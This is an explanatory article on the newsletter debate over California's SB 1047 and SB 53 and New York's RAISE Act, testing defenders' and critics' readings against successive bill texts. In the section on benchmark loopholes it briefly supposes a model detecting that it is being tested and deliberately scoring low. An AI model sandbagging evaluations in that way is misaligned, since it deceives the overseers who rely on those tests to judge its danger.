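# Newsletter guides defending state frontier AI bills: SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

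## The three bills and the writers who argued over them

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), its successor SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) are state bills meant to reduce the risk that the most powerful artificial intelligence models contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it. All three bills mainly regulate the companies that train very large models, rather than the businesses and people who use them.

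The bills drew a great deal of commentary, much of it in newsletters. Writers who favored a bill published guides to it in the form of posts, FAQs and annotated texts that went through the clauses and answered objections. Opponents published their own readings, and each side accused the other of misreading the text. Here, "defender" and "critic" describe only a writer's position on a given bill, since several of these writers agree on much else about AI.

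### What each bill set out to do

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, described the bill's aim as guardrails for the most powerful models, to avoid "the more catastrophic possibilities about which experts have raised alarms." SB 1047 dealt with how a company develops a model, while most state AI bills of the time dealt with what a system produces, such as deepfakes or discriminatory decisions.

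Scott Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a summary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the main duties in the version of SB 1047 that the legislature passed. A developer had to write and follow a safety and security protocol, take reasonable care to avoid causing or enabling a "critical harm," keep the ability to shut down the models it controlled, and hire an outside auditor every year. Companies renting out large computing clusters had to check who their customers were. The state attorney general could sue violators. The bill also protected whistleblowers and provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. Newsom objected in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

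After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025, and Wiener based SB 53 on its recommendations. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor." SB 53 relies on disclosure and requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and then to comply with it. Each company sets the standards in its own framework. Smaller developers that train equally large models have lighter duties. They must publish a shorter report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

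The RAISE Act, by Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, is also primarily a transparency bill, but the version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than SB 53. *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, an October 2025 article in Transformer, listed the differences. The bill covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, regardless of their revenue. It prohibited a company from releasing a model if its own tests found an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul's changes brought the bill closer to California's law. They replaced the spending threshold with annual revenue of more than $500 million and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million.

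### Compute, fine-tuning and open weights

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a computer processes enormous amounts of data and adjusts the weights a little at a time, using many additions and multiplications for each adjustment. The total number of these operations, measured in FLOP, is the model's training compute. Legislators use it as a rough stand-in for how capable, and so how dangerous, a model might be, because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can test the model yet.

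Both California bills set their computing threshold at 10^26 operations. According to Kohler, SB 1047's drafters adapted theirs from President Biden's executive order on AI. The March 2024 text of SB 1047 defined a "computing cluster" as a set of linked machines able to perform at least 10^20 operations per second. Running at its theoretical maximum, the slowest such cluster would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because they fall well short of that maximum.

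A fixed number of operations gets cheaper as chips improve, so a test based on compute alone would cover smaller and smaller companies over time. The final SB 1047 therefore added a second condition, that training cost more than $100 million. SB 53 instead protects smaller companies by reserving its heavier duties for companies with high revenue. This two-tier arrangement is easy to misread. Transformer first wrote that SB 53 applied to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, then corrected this to "most of SB 53" on 9 October 2025.

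After a developer finishes the initial training, anyone with access to the model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on contracts for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. The result is a derivative model, a term that also covers unmodified copies and other modifications. Fine-tuning can add skills, but it can also remove the original developer's safeguards.

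How much control the original developer keeps depends on whether it releases the weights. A company that offers its model only through its own website or interface can monitor how customers use it and switch it off. A company that publishes the weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, lets anyone download, run and alter them, and cannot recall the copies. Much of the argument over SB 1047 was about how responsible a developer should be for derivative models that others make from its open weights. The final text put separate responsibility on anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning, and it limited the shutdown duty to models that the developer controlled.

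### A timeline, and why the version matters

A bill in California starts in one house of the legislature, where it goes through committees and then to a vote of the full house. It then repeats the process in the other house. Legislators can amend it at most of these stages, and each round of amendments produces a new printed text. If the second house changes the bill, the first has to vote on the changes. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill but cannot edit the wording at that point.

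New York's process ends differently. After both houses pass a bill, the governor can in effect negotiate changes and sign it on the understanding that the legislature will enact them in a separate bill, called a chapter amendment. The text that the legislature passes and the governor signs may therefore not be the final wording of the law.

| Date | Bill | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | SB 1047 | Wiener introduces the bill |
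| 20 March 2024 | SB 1047 | Date of the amended text that the Senate Judiciary Committee hears on 2 April |
| 21 May 2024 | SB 1047 | The Senate passes the bill, 32–1 |
| 5 June and 3 July 2024 | SB 1047 | Further amended texts appear while the bill is in the Assembly |
| August 2024 | SB 1047 | Amendments remove the planned Frontier Model Division and adopt the "reasonable care" standard |
| 28 August 2024 | SB 1047 | The Assembly passes the bill with 48 votes in favor |
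| 29 September 2024 | SB 1047 | Newsom vetoes the bill |
| June 2025 | SB 53 | Newsom's working group publishes its final report |
| June 2025 | RAISE Act | New York's legislature passes the bill |
| 5 September 2025 | SB 53 | Date of the amended text that an Assembly committee hears on 11 September |
| September 2025 | SB 53 | The legislature passes the bill and Newsom signs it |
| December 2025 | RAISE Act | Hochul signs the bill with agreed changes |
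| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 | The law takes effect |
| 1 January 2027 | RAISE Act | The law is due to take effect |

Published vote counts for SB 1047 disagree. The figure of 32–1 appears both in the roll calls in LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) and in the June 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). For the Assembly vote, the bill tracker FastDemocracy lists 48 members in favor in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The blogger Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten after the veto, gave 49–15 for the Assembly and 29–9 for the Senate's last vote. His Assembly figure is one higher than the roll call's, so his Senate figure may also be wrong.

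The votes were also on different texts. In May 2024, 32 senators approved SB 1047, before the August amendments. The Senate also voted 37–0 for SB 53 before legislators cut it back. Among other changes, they dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), which reproduces the official digests of successive versions, shows that the bill changed substantially. In early summer 2024, a developer had to certify its compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. After the August amendments, it instead had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance, which was not under penalty of perjury. The first annual audits moved up from 2028 to 2026. The earlier text barred the release of a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can cause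 or enable" a critical harm, and the later text changed this to "will cause or materially enable." The March version exempted developers from most of its duties if they could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities before training, but this exemption was gone by the time the bill reached Newsom.

Even a single version of the bill could mislead a careful reader. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the words "in 2024" had accidentally stayed in the March definition of a covered model when an earlier round of amendments should have removed them. In June, the Assembly privacy committee considered the bill "as proposed to be amended," with changes that the printed text did not yet show. A guide or a criticism therefore describes only one version. Someone who warned in May about a clause that legislators deleted in August may have read it correctly, but anyone repeating the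 warning in September had not checked the current text.

### The defenders

Very few of the writers in this dispute were neutral when they first read the bills. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote the longest guides to SB 1047, publishes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He used to be a trader and a professional player of the card game Magic. He does not work for an AI company, and he founded a small policy nonprofit, Balsa Research. He thinks advanced AI could lead to human extinction and wants governments to act on that danger.

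Scott Alexander is the pen name of a psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with people who worry about AI risk. He disclosed a personal link to SB 1047. Someone had asked his former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator, who took the explanation seriously, and Alexander counts this as part of the story behind the bill. The rest of his account of the political fight came from anonymous sources on the bill's side, which he calls "we," so it is a useful but partisan inside history.

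The Center for AI Safety had the most direct stake of any defender. It is a San Francisco nonprofit that publishes a newsletter for general readers, and its political arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill and often helps draft it. The other two co-sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth organization, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group. Alexander credits Economic Security California Action's side of the coalition with the idea of CalCompute. He also reports that the center's founder, Dan Hendrycks, advised Elon Musk's company xAI, which supported the bill, and that Hendrycks gave up about $20 million of equity in an AI company after opponents called it a conflict of interest.

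The Center for AI Safety did not sponsor SB 53. Its newsletter issue *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called the bill the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047 and blamed the earlier bill's veto on industry lobbying and pressure from national Democratic leaders. The issue did not mention that the center's political arm had co-sponsored SB 1047, a fact that a reader new to the subject would have wanted to know.

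Transformer is closer to a news outlet. Its founder, Shakeel Hashim, is a journalist who previously handled communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and its publisher is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit. Its reporters interview legislators and search lobbying records, but the publication is sympathetic to regulation and has run an opinion piece by Bores supporting his own bill. SB53.info annotates the text of SB 53, so readers can see the statute and the explanation side by side.

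### The critics

Dean Ball writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*. During most of the fight over SB 1047, he was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University. In 2025 he advised the Trump White House on AI policy and then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Ball does not oppose all AI safety rules. After the veto, in a passage that Alexander quotes, he called the AI safety movement a long-term friend of people who want technological progress. In the same passage, he suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces so that audits, whistleblower protections and transparency could be considered separately.

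Neil Chilson, a lawyer and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies and generally opposes regulating them early. Brian Chau ran Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group that set out in 2024 to fight such AI regulation. Opposing these kinds of bills was part of both men's jobs, much as supporting SB 1047 was part of the job for its sponsors' staff.

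Jeremy Howard approached the subject as an engineer. He co-founded fast.ai, which teaches machine learning for free, and Answer.AI, a research company that builds on openly available models. Rules on fine-tuning and derivative models could affect his own work, and he knew from experience how developers make such models.

Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm with large investments in AI companies, so it had money at stake in the states' rules. Alexander described its campaign against SB 1047 as confrontational and dishonest, but thought other opponents may have had more political influence. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill, while Anthropic gave it measured support after legislators adopted some of the company's amendments. In New York, Andreessen Horowitz backed a lobbying group called the American Innovators Network. Transformer found that the group spent at least $300,000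 fighting AI regulation in the state in 2025, including almost $60,000 on Google ads against the RAISE Act.

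## February to April 2024: the first two readings of SB 1047

Dean Ball attacked SB 1047 the week Scott Wiener introduced it. In *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, a February 2024 post on *Hyperdimensional*, he wrote that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models," possibly across the whole country. He warned that he was not a lawyer and might get legal details wrong. The economist Tyler Cowen linked to the post from his blog, *Marginal Revolution*, and Zvi Mowshowitz answered it the same month in *On the Proposed California SB 1047*. Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section and concluded that he or Ball, or both, must be "extremely mistaken about what this bill says."

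Both men made mistakes, but they quoted enough of the bill for a patient reader to catch the errors. They were reading the 7 February version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The bill centered on the "positive safety determination." A developer could make one if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that a covered model had a hazardous capability, or might come close to having one, after allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications.

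Before training a model, the developer had to decide whether it could make this determination. If it could, it certified this to the state and avoided most of the other duties. Otherwise, it had to put precautions in place, train the model, and then test whether the model now qualified. If the model still did not qualify, the developer could release it only with reasonable safeguards, and not at all if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

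### Which models the bill covered

The bill covered models above the threshold of 10^26 operations and any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on the benchmarks, or standard tests, that developers commonly use to compare leading models. It also covered models that fell short on a particular benchmark but had "otherwise similar general capability."

Ball saw that this performance clause undercut the usual defense of a computing threshold, that only rich companies can reach it. A startup that matched the big models cheaply would have the same duties as OpenAI. He noted that new open models were matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, almost every week with a small fraction of its parameters. He also complained that the sentence about general capability left unclear what a model had to be similar to, and feared that a regulator could stretch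 it to cover all general-purpose models.

Mowshowitz called the definition "clear as day." He read it as covering any model that exceeded 10^26 operations or was as good as the current state of the art. He counted at most three existing models that could qualify (OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and perhaps Anthropic's Claude), none with open weights. If an open model reached that level, he expected it to come from Meta or the French company Mistral rather than a small startup.

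Mowshowitz was right about the models that existed in February 2024, and he could have gone further, because he had read the definition more broadly than he needed to. Wiener told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the largest models so far had probably used only about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. If "similar performance" meant similar to a model trained with 10^26 operations, even GPT-4 fell outside the bill. Still, Ball seems to have had a point when he asked "similar to what?", since two careful readers could disagree about what the comparison was.

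Ball was also right that the clause could affect small firms in the future. It had no minimum cost and no exemption by company size, so it could have covered a small company's cheap model once training methods improved enough. Mowshowitz's forecast of which companies would get there first was reasonable, but it did not change what the clause covered.

Another reason Mowshowitz expected the burden to be light was that, as he read the bill, any model behind the frontier could "automatically get a positive safety determination," and a developer would qualify as soon as someone else released a substantially better model. But under the introduced text, a developer could rely on scoring lower than another model only if that model had a positive safety determination itself, or if it was outside the bill and "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities. Scoring slightly below a leading model that was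 too dangerous to qualify would therefore not help a developer.

The same text contradicts Ball's claim about outlawing open source. Developers could still release open models below the threshold, which included every open model then in existence. They could also publish the weights of a covered model if they could make the safety determination. Without that determination, the developer of a covered model had to take steps to stop people from using the model, or a derivative of it, to cause critical harm, which is hard once the weights are public.

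Ball listed these duties and said they made open release impossible, but he began his quotation just after the words "Implement reasonable safeguards and requirements," which applied to the whole list. Leaving them out made a duty to take reasonable steps look like a duty to succeed. The duties were a real obstacle to releasing the most capable open models of the future, but Ball presented them as a ban on all new open models.

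### How a cost test replaced the performance clause

On 20 March, Wiener rewrote the performance clause to cover a model trained with enough computing power that it could reasonably be expected to perform at least as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024." This answered Ball's question about the standard of comparison, but it also tied that standard to 2024. Developers get more out of each operation every year, so smaller and cheaper training runs would eventually have reached the 2024 level.

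The Judiciary Committee, whose analysis was otherwise favorable to the bill, wrote that the definition of covered models "suffers from a lack of clarity" and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. A coalition of industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the definition both too broad and too narrow, arguing that the bill would burden capable but responsible models and miss small malicious ones. Wiener promised to clarify which future models the bill would cover.

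The clause nevertheless stayed in the 16 April text that FastDemocracy lists. FastDemocracy's bill history shows that the Senate amended the bill twice more, on 30 April and 16 May, and passed it on 21 May with the clause still in it. Ball's objection about small firms therefore applied to the bill throughout its time in the Senate.

Wiener deleted the clause on 5 June. The amended bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million, at average cloud prices at the time of training. The dollar figure would rise with inflation from 2026. The $100 million threshold was close to what 10^26 operations cost at the time. In February, the law firm Akin Gump's *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024) had put the cost of training a model with that many operations at more than $100 million.

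In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz called the change "The Big Flip". He disliked it because computing gets cheaper, so $100 million buys more operations each year and the new test becomes looser over time, whereas the old clause had become stricter. He cited rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations already cost between $70 million and $110 million, depending on the hardware. At the lower price, $100 million would pay for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and a developer could train a model of that size without being covered. If the price then halved, the limit would double to nearly 2.9 × 10^26.

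Mowshowitz thought Wiener had given way to lobbyists and to exaggerated claims about the bill. He thought the safety determination, which Wiener had by then renamed the limited duty exemption, already protected developers of weaker models. But he also wrote that it was "now Obvious Nonsense" to say that the bill would affect academics or small businesses. His "now" was a partial concession to Ball, because until June a small firm with a very efficient model could have been covered, and would have had to claim an exemption to escape most of the duties.

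### The safety determination before training

In his main practical objection, Ball asked how anyone could rule out a dangerous capability in a model that did not exist yet. He wrote that developers can predict a model's average scores before training it, but not every specific ability, and that some abilities appear unexpectedly during training.

Mowshowitz largely agreed with this. He liked the idea of making the determination early, but wrote that if a model is worth training, "you likely cannot actually know its safety in advance." He disagreed about what happened next. He saw the early determination as an "escape clause" that spared a developer further work if its model was plainly safe, while a developer that could not make it would train the model and test it afterwards.

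That account of the determination was more accurate. The industry coalition later told the Judiciary Committee that developers faced a "catch-22," because they had to train a model to test it but could not train it until they had judged it safe. The committee replied that a developer only had to determine *whether* it could make a positive safety determination. It expected that most developers of such powerful models would be unable to make one and would then train their models under precautions.

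Even lawyers could easily miss that the bill's process had two stages, one before training and one before commercial or public use. DLA Piper described only the first in *California's SB-1047* (2024), published on 20 February, which told clients that the bill required developers "to make certain safety determinations before training AI models." Another law firm, Benesch, described the new testing and determinations in its alert *California Senator Scott Wiener Introduced New Bill* (2024) only as requirements before commercial or public use.

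Ball told his readers that the bill "sort of" allowed models without a positive safety determination to exist, but he put the steps in the wrong order. In his account, a developer took a long list of precautions and then chose between certifying the model as safe and starting to train it. In the bill, those precautions applied to developers that had not been able to certify their models.

Mowshowitz made the more serious mistake. "But no one is saying you cannot train," he wrote, "unless I am missing something?" The bill required developers without a determination to "refrain from initiating training" if there remained an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. Ball had quoted this clause in full in the post that Mowshowitz was answering, but Mowshowitz left it out of his own summary of the section. He also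 told readers that precautions would come up only if a developer could not certify its model after training, although the bill required cybersecurity protections, a shutdown capability and a written safety plan before training started.

The clause banned training only where risk remained, which implies that a developer could first reduce the danger, for example by securing the weights and restricting access. A model with an alarming capability might pose little risk inside a well-guarded laboratory. But a developer that could not reduce the risk enough had to stop, and it had to make that judgment before it had built the model, with very little information.

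Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, came to a similar view in May. In Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, he counted the objection to this clause among the reasonable ones. He said the clause made less sense than the other rules because a company can test a model for dangerous abilities only after training it. He wondered whether it meant only that the state could get angry at a developer if something bad happened, and agreed that "this part should be clarified."

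One possible defense of Mowshowitz depends on the meaning of "refrain." In June the Assembly privacy committee considered a parallel clause that required developers to refrain from releasing dangerous models. Citing a dictionary, it suggested that the clause might only require them to try their best not to. That reading seems strained, because the list containing the clause began with "shall do all of the following." The committee raised it in order to replace "refrain" with a clear prohibition.

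Legislators changed both parts of the scheme within months. On 16 April, they changed "shall determine" to "may determine," so a developer could skip the early determination and go straight to the precautions. In June, the Assembly privacy committee proposed abolishing the exemption. The committee found it confusing to ask developers to assess a model "before it exists," a point close to one Ball had made in February. The 5 June text still contained the duty to refrain from training, but the committee did not include it when listing the pre-training duties under its amended version. The bill still prohibited releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained.

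### Covered guidance

Developers also had to follow "covered guidance." This included applicable guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, and from the planned Frontier Model Division. It also included the practices of companies with comparable models, applicable standards from standard-setting organizations, and safety standards that relevant academic or nonprofit experts commonly accepted.

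Ball wrote, "All of these things, not some," and asked sarcastically whether these sources would never contradict one another. Mowshowitz replied that the law does not work that way. He quoted the definition, which began "any of the following," and said that California would review outside standards and decide which applied.

The bill's text supported Ball's reading on the word "all." The phrase "any of the following" determined which documents counted as covered guidance. A separate clause required a developer without a safety determination to "implement all covered guidance." Mowshowitz's only comment on that clause in his notes was "Okie dokie." The definition also didn't make any state body responsible for deciding which outside standards were applicable. The Frontier Model Division could issue its own guidance, but a developer would have had to work out for itself which academic and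 nonprofit experts were relevant and what they commonly recognized.

Mowshowitz was probably right that no judge would punish a company for failing to obey two contradictory standards at once. He also argued more broadly that critics imagine a world where the state enforces every law exactly as written, in which everyone would soon be in jail. This is true of most laws, but it was an awkward argument to make in a post that told its readers to read the bill, and it fit this bill poorly. Under the February text, the attorney general "shall commence a civil action" on reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the law, and courts had to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. Judges could order preventive measures, such as deleting a model, only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the attorney general had no discretion over whether to sue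 until the 16 April version changed "shall commence" to "may bring."

Wiener told the Judiciary Committee that the definition was deliberately loose because the field was changing and nobody could yet list every appropriate guideline or the organizations that would write them. The committee accepted the reason but called the language "arguably overly vague." On 16 April, Wiener removed from the definition the two categories Ball had quoted in February: academic and nonprofit experts, and standard-setting organizations. The rest, including the practices of comparable companies, remained until the Assembly privacy committee struck the whole term in June.

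### The loopholes Mowshowitz found

Mowshowitz was much less satisfied with the bill than his reply to Ball suggests. In his section-by-section notes, in the first half of the same post, he wrote that the bill was "a good start" and would do more good than harm, but he worried that it was too weak for the dangers he cared about most. He also disliked California acting as if it were the federal government, and called the public computing cluster "a terrible idea."

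He most sharply criticized the rule that let a developer make a safety determination if its model scored lower than another model on the relevant benchmarks. A developer could make its model look weak by leaving certain material out of the training data. A more capable model might also score lower without any cheating, because companies often tune their models to do well on well-known tests, and this could have inflated the earlier model's scores.

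The model might also detect that it was being tested and deliberately score low. Or it might perform better than its developer had predicted, which mattered a good deal because the rule allowed the comparison before training. Finally, the benchmarks might be poor measures of danger. A model could do badly on school-style exams and still help someone plan a cyberattack.

The bill partly addressed this by providing that a determination did not count if the developer had ignored reasonably foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its testing. But a weakness was foreseeable only if another developer of a comparable model, or certain official or testing bodies, had identified it by the time of release. The first company to discover a new way of gaming a benchmark would therefore have been hard to catch. By 16 April the bill also required that the model have no greater general capability than the one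 it was compared with. This dealt with the crudest form of sabotage, in which a strong model fails selected tests, but developers still had to judge general capability without an agreed way to measure it.

Some of Mowshowitz's other complaints were the opposite of Ball's. Ball thought the rules would make models without a determination hard to sell. Mowshowitz was surprised that companies could release such models at all, and doubted that "reasonable safeguards" would be enough. He also thought the penalties might be too weak in practice, and wrote that a company that wanted to ignore the law probably could. The bill capped fines at 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

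### Ball's April restatement

In April, Cowen published *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, a short summary of Ball's case. Ball wrote that the bill's basic mechanism was to make developers "guarantee," with extensive paperwork and under penalty of perjury, that their models had no hazardous capability. He asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they first had to guarantee, at the risk of jail, that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes.

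"Guarantee" was not a fair paraphrase of the standard, which was whether a developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. A developer that could not meet it could still train and release a model by the longer route. The version that the Judiciary Committee considered on 2 April also protected honest mistakes. A developer that wrongly judged its model safe before training still complied with that part of the bill if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other requirements.

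The bill's wording was strict, though, and supporters sometimes made it sound milder. Even reasonably excluding a possibility is a demanding standard, and the developer also had to exclude the possibility that the model came close. On 5 June, Wiener replaced this wording with "provide reasonable assurance" and added that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty." That month, the Assembly privacy committee, which strongly supported the bill, described developers as responsible for "guaranteeing" the safety of fine-tuned versions of their models.

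The comparison with Apple left out the size of the harms and how much the model contributed to them. Under the bill, a capability was hazardous only if it could enable mass casualties, $500 million of damage or something comparably severe, in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without a covered model. Ordinary serious crimes committed with a computer would have fallen far short of this threshold. Ball also wrote that the bill referred to models causing "tens of millions in damage," although he had quoted the correct figure of $500 million in February.

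His other example was harder to dismiss. In February he had shown GPT-4 writing an email that a hacker could use to trick a wastewater plant's staff into giving up their passwords. In April he asked whether such an email would count as using a model to attack critical infrastructure, and answered "quite possibly so." The bill required that the harm be much harder to cause without the model. That suggests the email would not count, since plenty of people can write a convincing one without help. But Alexander considered the same example in May and agreed that the bill could be clearer about it.

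Ball had earlier written that the bill would outlaw all new open models. He now wrote, more cautiously, that it "could make it nearly impossible" to open-source models at the current frontier, let alone future ones. He based this partly on the shutdown requirement, which he read more broadly than the bill's defenders did. He was still wrong about the current frontier, because the leading models of April 2024 were below the threshold as far as anyone outside the companies knew. The worry was reasonable for later and more dangerous models, and Alexander accepted in May that companies might eventually be unable to release such models openly, which he thought sounded good.

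## May 2024: misreadings the guides corrected

At the end of April 2024, many people in the technology industry began attacking SB 1047 on Twitter and Substack. Part of the alarm came from a claim that the legislature had "fast tracked" the bill, which the bill's record does not support. The Senate Judiciary Committee had heard it on 2 April. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) shows another committee voting for it on 23 April and the Appropriations Committee placing it on the "suspense file" on 6 May. Bills that would cost the state money wait there for a later hearing, in this case on 16 May.

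Three guides followed within days of one another. Zvi Mowshowitz published a long Q&A in his newsletter answering every objection he could find, including those he had asked for on Twitter, then condensed it for the magazine *Asterisk*. In *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, he wrote that some objections were helpful, some came from not reading the bill carefully, and some were "alarmist rhetoric." Scott Alexander summarized both pieces for readers of Astral Codex Ten. He was skeptical of the bill at first, but Mowshowitz's work persuaded him that critics were misrepresenting it. The second and third guides were mostly shorter versions of Mowshowitz's original close reading, so a mistake in it could easily reach all three audiences.

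The guides are based on the 16 April text. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists two more versions before the Senate vote, but the disputed definitions and developer duties seem to have stayed the same until 5 June, since the words legislators struck out that day match the April wording.

### Prison for a mistake on a form

Brian Chau wrote that the bill "would make it a felony to make a paperwork mistake" and would invite selective harassment. Jeremy Howard worried that it could "inadvertently criminalize the activities of well-intentioned developers."

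They were reacting to the bill's perjury provisions. Under the April text that FastDemocracy lists, a developer that claimed a limited duty exemption had to certify the basis for it under penalty of perjury. A developer without an exemption had to certify every year, under the same penalty, that it was complying with the bill, and its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign. Otherwise, the bill relied on civil lawsuits, in which a court can order a company to pay or to stop but cannot send anyone to prison.

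Perjury under Section 118 of California's Penal Code requires willfully stating as true something material that one knows to be false, and Mowshowitz told his readers about the knowledge requirement. An engineer who tested a model honestly, certified the result and turned out to be wrong would not have committed the crime. Alexander called the certificates the government's way of saying "it's on the honor system." He is a psychiatrist, and he wrote that he fills out medical leave forms under penalty of perjury and does not go to jail if his diagnosis is wrong.

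The guides left out section 125 of the same code, which treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as a knowing lie. An executive who flatly certified that an untested model was harmless might have been treated as lying, even without knowing of any danger. But the bill called for the basis of a claimed exemption, so an honest developer could describe its tests and its remaining doubts. The developer even had to assess, in its annual certificate, the risk that its safety plan would not be enough.

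Mowshowitz also predicted that prosecutors would almost never bring such a case, but his evidence for this was weaker. In the Q&A he cited 300 to 400 federal perjury prosecutions a year, out of more than 80,000 criminal cases. For California in 2022, he counted nine convictions for perjury, contempt and intimidation combined, with none in the Northern District, which includes San Francisco. Those nine convictions appear to be federal too, since the Northern District is a federal court district. Lying on an SB 1047 certificate would have been a state crime, and federal figures do not show how often California's own prosecutors charge perjury. In *Asterisk*, the nine convictions seem to have become "only a handful of prosecutions in all of 2022," which would leave out any prosecutions that did not end in conviction.

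One reader replied to the Q&A that when governments want to go after someone who is otherwise innocent, they use crimes that go unprosecuted 99 percent of the time, such as mistakes on forms. A low average rate of prosecution is little comfort to someone who fears being singled out. The legal definition protected that person better than Mowshowitz's prediction did, since even a hostile prosecutor would have had to prove that the statement was knowingly false or made without knowing whether it was true.

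After the Senate passed the bill, Dean Ball warned in *California Senate Passes SB 1047* (2024) that the planned Frontier Model Division would write the jury instructions for developers charged with perjury. The clause he quoted let the division propose model instructions for cases "involving violations of Section 22603," the section containing the developers' duties. The state's Judicial Council could adopt or ignore them. The division had to consider how rigorous a developer's safety plan was and whether following it might have prevented a particular harm. Those questions belong in a civil case about carelessness and have little bearing on whether somebody lied. A false certificate might also have violated Section 22603, so Ball's interpretation was possible, but the text did not mention perjury cases.

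Ball also pointed out that the Senate Appropriations Committee listed "increased incarceration costs" among the bill's expenses. This shows that the committee took the criminal penalty seriously enough to budget for it, but not that it expected honest developers to go to prison.

Mowshowitz was too reassuring about honest mistakes, which could still have cost a company money. He called good faith "a complete defense" and wrote that a developer that had wrongly claimed an exemption had 30 days to report the error. The bill's explicit protection for good-faith errors covered only exemptions claimed before training, and the 30 days ran from the end of training. A developer that found its mistake a year after release would have missed the deadline and would have had to argue that claiming the exemption had been reasonable at the time.

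### Police powers for the Frontier Model Division

Chau's group, Alliance for the Future, claimed in a call to action that the Frontier Model Division would have "police powers" and could "throw model developers in jail for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research." In a separate analysis, Chau wrote that the bill concentrated power, "even military power," in the division.

The division would have been an office within California's Department of Technology. It could not have arrested anyone or blocked the release of a model, and developers would not have needed its approval. The attorney general would have brought any lawsuits, and only a court could have imposed a fine or ordered a shutdown. Mowshowitz explained all this correctly. Chau may have been thinking of a provision under which the division would appoint a committee to advise the governor on when AI might justify a state of emergency.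 The governor alone would have decided whether to declare one.

But Mowshowitz also denied that the bill created a new regulatory agency. He wrote that the division would issue guidance, help companies coordinate on safety, appoint a committee on open source, publish incident reports and process certifications, and added, "That's all." His list left out the division's powers to advise the attorney general on possible violations and to charge developers fees to cover its costs. It also left out a requirement that companies renting out large computing clusters keep records about their customers for seven years and hand them over if the division or the attorney general asked.

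More importantly, developers without an exemption had to follow the division's guidance, and their safety plans had to meet any further criteria the division set. Mowshowitz told *Asterisk* readers that developers wrote the plans and that "the government does not dictate what they are." That was true of a plan's first draft, but not of everything the plan had to include.

An office that sets requirements for an industry, collects its reports and charges it fees is a regulator in the ordinary sense, even if a different official brings the lawsuits. In its April analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the office as "a state entity to oversee the development of these models." Chau had called it "a new regulatory entity in California," and Mowshowitz was wrong to include that phrase among the claims he dismissed as false.

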